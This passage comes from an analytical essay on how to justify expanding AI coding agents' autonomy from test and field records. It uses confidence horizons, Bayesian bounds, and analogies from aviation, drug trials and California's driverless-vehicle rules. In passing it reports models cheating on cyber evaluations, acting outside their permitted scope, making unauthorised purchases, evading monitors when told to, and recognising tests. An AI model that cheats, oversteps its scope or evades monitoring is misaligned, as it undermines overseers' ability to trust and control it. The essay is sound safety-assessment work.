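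Counting precursors only works if agents with fewer of them also go on to cause less harm, and the incidents of 2026 give that link weak support at best. Shortly before its own incident, AISI reported that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These results were a fair warning that agents would leave their permitted scope, but they didn't predict well which ones would. Days later, Sol acted outside its scope in a much smaller share of runs than Mythos 5, an Anthropic model related to Mythos Preview. The models and tasks differed, so this is weak evidence either way.

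There is also a more general reason for caution. The rate of harm is the rate of precursors multiplied by the chance that each one gets past the safeguards:

| | Precursors per 1,000 tasks | Share that get past safeguards | Harms per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 10 | 1% | 1 |
| Newer agent | 2 | 10% | 2 |

In this invented example, the newer agent has a better test record but does twice as much damage. The pattern is plausible. Astra received fewer severe flags than Sol in OpenAI's replay, but OpenAI also found Astra better at evading monitors when told to. Precursor counts are safest for comparing agents of similar ability behind the same safeguards.

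A list of precursors drawn from past accidents can also miss new dangers. AISI found such information valuable for assessing models, but says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still an open problem.

### Making trials more like real use

One remedy is to replay real work, as OpenAI did with 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending, with a language model simulating the tools. A monitor then graded each result from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at level 3, and flagged neither at level 4.

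If each of those flags counted as a high-severity outcome, Astra would pass a threshold of "none in 300" about 83% of the time and Sol about 67%. At 10,000 tasks a month, Astra would still produce about six such outcomes a month.

The replays were fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the genuine record from each pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Leaving out tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test barely changed the comparison. But replaying a single turn can't show harm that builds up over a week, and replaying old tasks can't cover new uses. OpenAI also considers the results a better guide to its internal use than to use by customers, whose work may differ from its own.

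A developer should also test the configuration that customers will get. On deliberately difficult workplace tasks, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases 18.8% of the time. With the standard instructions on when to ask for confirmation, the rate was 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Separate tests without safeguards are still worth running to find out how much depends on them. Even results from the full configuration reflect only the protections in place on the day of the test, and attackers will keep looking for ways around them.

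Once the agent is in limited use, the developer can compare how often minor failures occur in testing and in the field. Severe failures are too rare to compare this way. Suppose the coding agent made faulty edits in 2% of test episodes, and engineers then find them in 4% of its first 5,000 supervised tasks. The trial understated ordinary failures by half, so the developer has little reason to trust the trial's bound on severe ones. A close match would be encouraging, although severe failures could still have different causes from minor ones.

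Finally, a budget can limit how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the results can be treated much like those from tests it saw in training. For the coding agent, the rule might exclude episodes with signs of recognition from the required 300, but still count any severe outcome in them as a breach. At the highest recognition rate Apollo measured, the team would need to run about 600 episodes to get 300 that count. If the developer also set a maximum recognition rate of 5%, a trial above that rate would produce no verdict.

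Such a limit gives the developer a reason to train the agent to stop mentioning tests, which would hide the problem. The test team could guard against this by varying the evidence that a setting is real, as AISI did with Mythos 5, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. AISI has also built a tool that simulates more realistic deployments, but simulations will have to keep getting more realistic as models get better at noticing flaws.

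### What a coarse log can hide

Comparing tests with deployment requires good field data. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. In their example, a detailed log of 50,000 decisions shows two failures of each kind, while a coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing between the kinds. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to such logs and find that coarse data can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

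A simplified example shows how missing detail can mislead. Suppose a software monitor allows or blocks each of the coding agent's commands. An assessor is 90% confident that the monitor is cautious, meaning that 99% of its errors are needless blocks. Otherwise, it is careless, and half of its errors let a harmful command through. Cautious and careless monitors make errors equally often.

If a log records only that the monitor made four errors, the assessor's confidence in the monitor stays at 90%. If it also records that two were needless blocks and two were missed dangers, that confidence falls to about 1.4%, because a careless monitor is over 600 times as likely as a careful one to produce that mix. A total error count therefore leaves out the most important evidence, which is the type of each error.

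The type of each error is hard to record. If a car brakes and doesn't crash, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Likewise, once the software blocks a command, nobody sees what the command would have done. Someone has to reconstruct that, and Salako and Muhammad warn that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may not be definitive. Their own calculations assume that the labels are right.

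The log also has to record operating conditions. Salako and Muhammad analyse one narrow set of conditions at a time, such as dry city streets by day, within one speed range and on one software version. Suppose the coding agent completes 9,900 documentation edits and 100 database changes without a severe failure. The upper bound on its severe failure rate is 0.03% for all 10,000 tasks, but 3% for database changes alone. If the log doesn't separate the two, a customer who wants the agent mainly for databases could rely on a bound that is 100 times too low.

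## How fast autonomy can expand on the evidence

Suppose the coding agent passes its gate and completes 1,000 tasks on internal tools without a high-severity outcome. The company must then decide how many more tasks to allow before it reviews the record again. A single gate doesn't determine the right number, which could be 2,000 or 200,000.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to calculate how much further a system can run while the chance of any mishap stays below, say, 5%. The paper calls this amount of future operation the confidence horizon. For self-driving vehicles, the paper's example, this calculation replaces trying to show that a vehicle's accident rate is below some tiny limit.

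### Prior confidence and the size of the next step

The calculation requires the amount of mishap-free operation so far and the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The assessor doesn't have to say how bad any faults would be, because the method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever failure rate makes the forecast worst.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the coding agent has no dangerous fault. After 1,000 clean tasks, the forecast for the next 3,000 works as follows:

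- The worst failure rate for a faulty agent is about one mishap in 2,100 tasks. A much higher rate would probably have shown up already, and a much lower one would do little damage in the next 3,000 tasks.
- An agent with this rate had a 62% chance of completing the first 1,000 tasks cleanly. The clean record therefore lowers the chance that the agent is faulty from 10% to 6.4%.
- A faulty agent has a 76% chance of at least one mishap in the next 3,000 tasks.
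- The chance of a mishap is therefore 6.4% × 76%, or 4.9%.

The company can be 95% confident that the next 3,000 tasks will be free of mishaps. The same prior confidence supports three times the past operation whether the agent has done 1,000 tasks or 100,000. Bishop and colleagues give these values for other steps:

| Next step as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for 99% |
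|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

The size of the step depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who claims 92% instead of 90% may take a step of five times the past operation instead of three, yet few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. For a step of 100 times the past operation, the assessor must be about as confident before seeing the evidence as after, so the clean record adds almost nothing. A cautious company could limit each step to the amount of work the agent has already done, which requires prior confidence of only 82%.

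### Growth shortens the horizon in calendar time

A horizon of 3,000 tasks lasts three months at 1,000 tasks a month but little more than a week at 10,000. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of time. Let k be the permitted step as a multiple of past operation. The fleet may then reach k + 1 times its past total, which takes √(k + 1) times as long as it has run so far. The horizon in calendar time is therefore

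(√(k + 1) − 1) × the past period.

If the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, then after one clean year, a step of three times the past operation lasts one more year, and a step of five times lasts about 1.45 years. These durations are the same for any constant rate.

Bishop and colleagues give the example of a specialised vehicle for a restricted site, such as a mine. Five of them run for 24 months without a mishap, and the assessor's prior confidence is 92%. These 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, this horizon falls to 10 months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Phasing the expansion gives the manufacturer more time to find a problem before it uses up the operation its evidence supports.

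Software can spread much faster than vehicles. If use of the coding agent doubles every month, it will do about as many tasks next month as in all previous months combined. A step that allows three times as many further tasks as the agent has already done will then last only two months. If the doubling continues, each later step of that size will also last two months, however long the agent has run without a mishap.

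Delays in discovering harm make this worse. Suppose the company typically takes two months to notice a leaked password. Only tasks more than two months old can count as clean, and with monthly doubling these make up a quarter of the total. They support three times as many further tasks, but the agent has already done that many in the past two months, so the company has no evidence left to justify continuing, let alone expanding.

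### The first step

With no past operation there is no horizon, so the first 1,000 tasks need another justification. One option is to count the stress episodes as past operation. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, a stressful test can support a claim about ordinary use if testers give a larger share of the test to types of task that fail more often, while keeping the tasks within each type representative of ordinary use. The failure rate in ordinary use should then be no higher than in the test.

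On that basis, and with 90% prior confidence, 300 clean stress episodes would support 900 ordinary tasks. But the argument fails if the agent can tell tests from ordinary tasks.

The company can also limit how bad the agent could be if the main safety claim is wrong, since most of the early risk comes from that possibility. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes using a backup claim, such as a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) reports that evidence for even a modest backup claim can improve the risk bound during early operation.

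Suppose the coding agent's developer is 90% confident that the agent causes a severe outcome in at most one in a million tasks. If the developer is wrong and the rate is 1 in 100, a severe outcome in the first 1,000 tasks is almost certain, so the overall risk is about 10%. If permissions and backups ensure that the rate can't exceed 1 in 10,000, the overall risk falls to about 1%. The developer could reasonably start on that basis. Strigini adds that the claim of a 1 in 10,000 limit eventually stops helping, because a long enough record without severe outcomes rules out the same high rates.

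### An agent that is safe but not perfect

A language model that writes and runs code almost certainly has some dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone can be very confident that a car for public roads is free of faults. They think such confidence is more plausible for a simple safety monitor, like one that brakes for a fixed obstacle. The closest equivalent for the coding agent is the software that blocks forbidden commands.

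For more complex systems, they suggest that the assessor state confidence in a very low failure rate instead of zero. The calculation is nearly the same as long as that low rate would cause few mishaps over the next step. The table applies both versions to the coding agent, with 90% prior confidence and steps of three times the past operation. The last column assumes even a safe agent fails once in a million tasks.

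| Clean tasks so far | Next step | Chance of a severe outcome if a safe agent never fails | Chance if a safe agent fails once in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 16,000 | 48,000 | 4.9% | 9.4% |

The difference is small at first but almost doubles the risk by the third step. After that, the developer can't keep multiplying the workload by four, because even a safe agent would have a 5% chance of causing a severe outcome in about 51,000 tasks. No clean record can support a longer step at 95% confidence. At 10,000 tasks a month, the developer would have to renew its permission at least every five months.

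A longer horizon requires evidence that the safe rate is lower than one in a million. Bishop and colleagues point out that an assessor who starts with a bound of 1 in 1,000 would still predict that rate after a billion clean demands, a prediction they call neither useful nor credible. They suggest that manufacturers lower the bound by continuing simulation and verification while the vehicles operate. For the coding agent, such evidence could include reviews of the permission software and regular drills in restoring data.

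The extension is easiest to use early on. In another example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence of no mishap. This again supports a next step of three times the past operation, so the company could run one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres per month, the approximation holds well for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

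### More work and new kinds of work

The horizon applies only if future work resembles past work. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer driving record to predict safety in winter. More autonomy often changes what an agent does as well as how much it does. For example, when OpenAI moves a model from research to internal deployment, the model gains access to the internet and company systems.

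The company therefore has to calculate the horizon, like the upper confidence bound, separately for each kind of work. Suppose the agent has done 16,000 clean tasks on internal tools, of which 200 changed a database. If the assessor has 90% prior confidence in its database work, the record supports only 600 more database changes, though it supports 48,000 more internal tasks overall. It supports no customer-facing changes, because the agent has never made one without approval. Customer-facing changes need their own gate and should start small.

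A clean record under human approval may not predict how the agent behaves alone, because engineers who approve each change also correct the agent and stop it from continuing after a mistake. The company could have engineers record what the agent would have done without their correction and count any precursor they find. It could also let the agent finish tasks alone on a disposable copy of the code before anyone reviews the result.

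### What an update does to the record

The calculations also assume that the system doesn't change, but AI developers often update their models several times a year. Even an update that makes a model safer can make the whole system more dangerous. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained the driving software of a simulated car and saved it at successive stages. They recorded crashes without a safety monitor, then replayed them with a monitor that could brake during the last two seconds.

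Further training of the driving software could make the monitor less effective, because a growing share of the remaining dangerous situations were kinds the monitor couldn't handle. Training could even make the driving software safer by itself but the car as a whole less safe. A developer therefore can't test a new coding model alone and assume the old permission software will stop the same share of its mistakes.

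Some evidence from the old version may still be useful. Salako and colleagues study the case where an assessor is fairly confident that a new version is no worse than the old one. A clean record for the old version at first reduces the testing that the new one needs, sometimes to zero. But as that record grows further, the testing required starts to rise, eventually without limit.

This happens because the old version comes to look almost perfect, which makes "no worse than the old version" a harder standard for the new version to meet. The assessor's stated belief allows that the old version was excellent and the new one is bad, and a pessimistic calculation eventually gives that case nearly all the weight.

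*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids the problem with a stronger assumption, which it calls unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, *whatever* the old version's true failure rate was. More evidence that the old version is safe then never lowers confidence in the new one. But until the new version has operated, confidence in it can't exceed the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

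Suppose the coding agent's developer is 95% confident that an update did not make the agent less safe. Its goal is a severe-outcome rate of 1 in a million, and it wants to be 99% confident that the new version's rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Even if the old version had an unlimited clean record, the new one would need about 16,700 clean tasks. With no old record and 90% prior confidence that the new version meets the goal, it would need about 24,200, so the old record reduces the testing by about a third.

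The stronger assumption is easiest to justify when a change can only remove failures. If the developer adds a rule that blocks more commands and the agent otherwise behaves the same, every remaining failure was already possible. But the agent may look for a way around the rule, so the developer still has to test the change. Fixing a known bug can also justify the assumption, although fixes sometimes introduce new bugs.

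Replacing the language model is much harder to defend. Even if the developer's newer models are usually safer, the new one could be an exception. Unless the developer has specific evidence that this replacement is no worse, the agent should return to the first step.

### Ladders in aviation, medicine and driving

Rushby uses similar reasoning in *Indefeasible Assurance* to explain how regulators can sensibly certify aircraft software that nobody could test for long enough. Only a few aircraft of a new type are flying when it enters service, so flight tests need to support confidence for only about the first six months. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next period, when more aircraft are flying. If a problem appears, the regulator can ground the fleet until the manufacturer fixes it, as happened with the Boeing 787.

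Aviation has another set of stepped limits for twin-engine airliners, which must stay within a set flying time of an airport in case an engine fails. Regulators extended that time as engines became more reliable. US guidance has tied routes up to 120 minutes from an airport to a rate of about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and routes up to 180 minutes to about 0.02. The allowed shutdown rate falls proportionally more than the flying time grows, so at those rates the chance that the second engine also fails during the diversion drops from about 0.01% at the shorter limit to 0.006% at the longer one, if the engines fail independently.

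Engine shutdowns, a precursor to crashes, happen often enough for airlines to measure, and crews usually survive them. A coding agent's developer could likewise require fewer blocked deletions per 1,000 tasks before each expansion of the agent's autonomy, as long as the permission software keeps blocking the same share of attempted deletions.

Early trials of cancer drugs raise the dose instead of the amount of use. In the common "3+3" design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe reaction that meets a written definition, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of them reacts severely. If two or more patients react severely at a dose, the doctors stop raising it and usually return to a lower one.

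This rule allows a lot of harm. A dose that causes severe reactions in 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing, and one that causes them in 10% has a 91% chance. Doctors accept this partly because the patients are often seriously ill and may have few other treatments. That reason doesn't apply to a company testing a coding agent. But doctors must still test the intermediate doses after a clean record at a low dose, and the company could likewise test each new level of autonomy directly.

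California's rules for driverless vehicles tie permits to test mileage. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for commercial deployment. Automotive Fleet reports that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a structured safety case.

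Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that heavy vehicles must drive at least 200,000 of their million test miles in California, which partly addresses the difference between test conditions and later use. Manufacturers must also get a permit modification for certain changes. Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026) reports that the Teamsters union has sued the DMV over the truck rules, while the first companies have received approval to test.

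The mileage requirements can exclude very dangerous vehicles but provide little evidence about rare accidents. If a light vehicle drove its 100,000 test miles without injuring anyone, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its injury rate at about one per 33,000 miles. Human drivers cause a reported injury about once in 1.3 million miles. With 90% prior confidence, those injury-free miles would support another 300,000 miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover that distance in five days. Most of the argument for a large commercial fleet therefore has to come from the safety case and careful expansion after the permit is granted.

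### Moving back down

California can also withdraw permission. Covington reports that the DMV may revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk", although the rules don't define the latter. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that the department can impose targeted restrictions. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways in November 2026 as an imminent hazard after recent incidents. Such a restriction removes one type of exposure without necessarily ending the rest of the service.

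Under the simplest version of the confidence horizon, a single mishap removes all confidence, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. Suppose the coding agent has its first severe outcome on task 20,000, and the developer had been 90% confident that the rate of such outcomes was one in a million tasks. If the other 10% was on a rate of 1 in 20,000, confidence in the lower rate falls to about 32%.

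A mishap much later is weaker evidence that an agent is dangerous. An agent that causes a severe outcome once in a million tasks on average has about a 10% chance of causing one in its first 100,000 tasks and a 50% chance in its first 700,000. A strict rule will therefore eventually demote some good agents. This is probably justified when the harm is irreversible, since the company can't tell at the time whether the agent is good but unlucky or dangerous.

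The rules for moving down should also say how the agent can move back up. The coding agent's might be:

| Event | Immediate change | Condition for moving back up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes irreversible harm | Human approval returns for every change | A repaired version passes a new, larger trial, and every record restarts at zero |
| A safeguard stops a precursor | Human approval returns for that kind of work | The developer finds and fixes the cause, and that kind of work restarts at the first step |
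| The developer replaces the model without specific evidence that the new one is no worse | The agent returns to the first step for all work | The new model builds a clean record at each step |
| Logs or monitoring fail | The agent gets no new work without approval | The developer restores them, and tasks from the gap don't count as clean |

A repair shouldn't automatically restore the old horizon. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement. Reducing autonomy should also be easier than expanding it. An engineer on call should be able to reinstate the approval requirement immediately, while someone outside the development team should have to sign off on a return to unsupervised work.

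The company also has to keep enough staff to resume reviewing the agent's work. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per task, approving 10,000 tasks a month takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten full-time engineers. A company that has reassigned them all will be under pressure to leave the agent unsupervised after a breach. It should therefore give the agent only as much work as its remaining staff could review, or be prepared to stop the excess.
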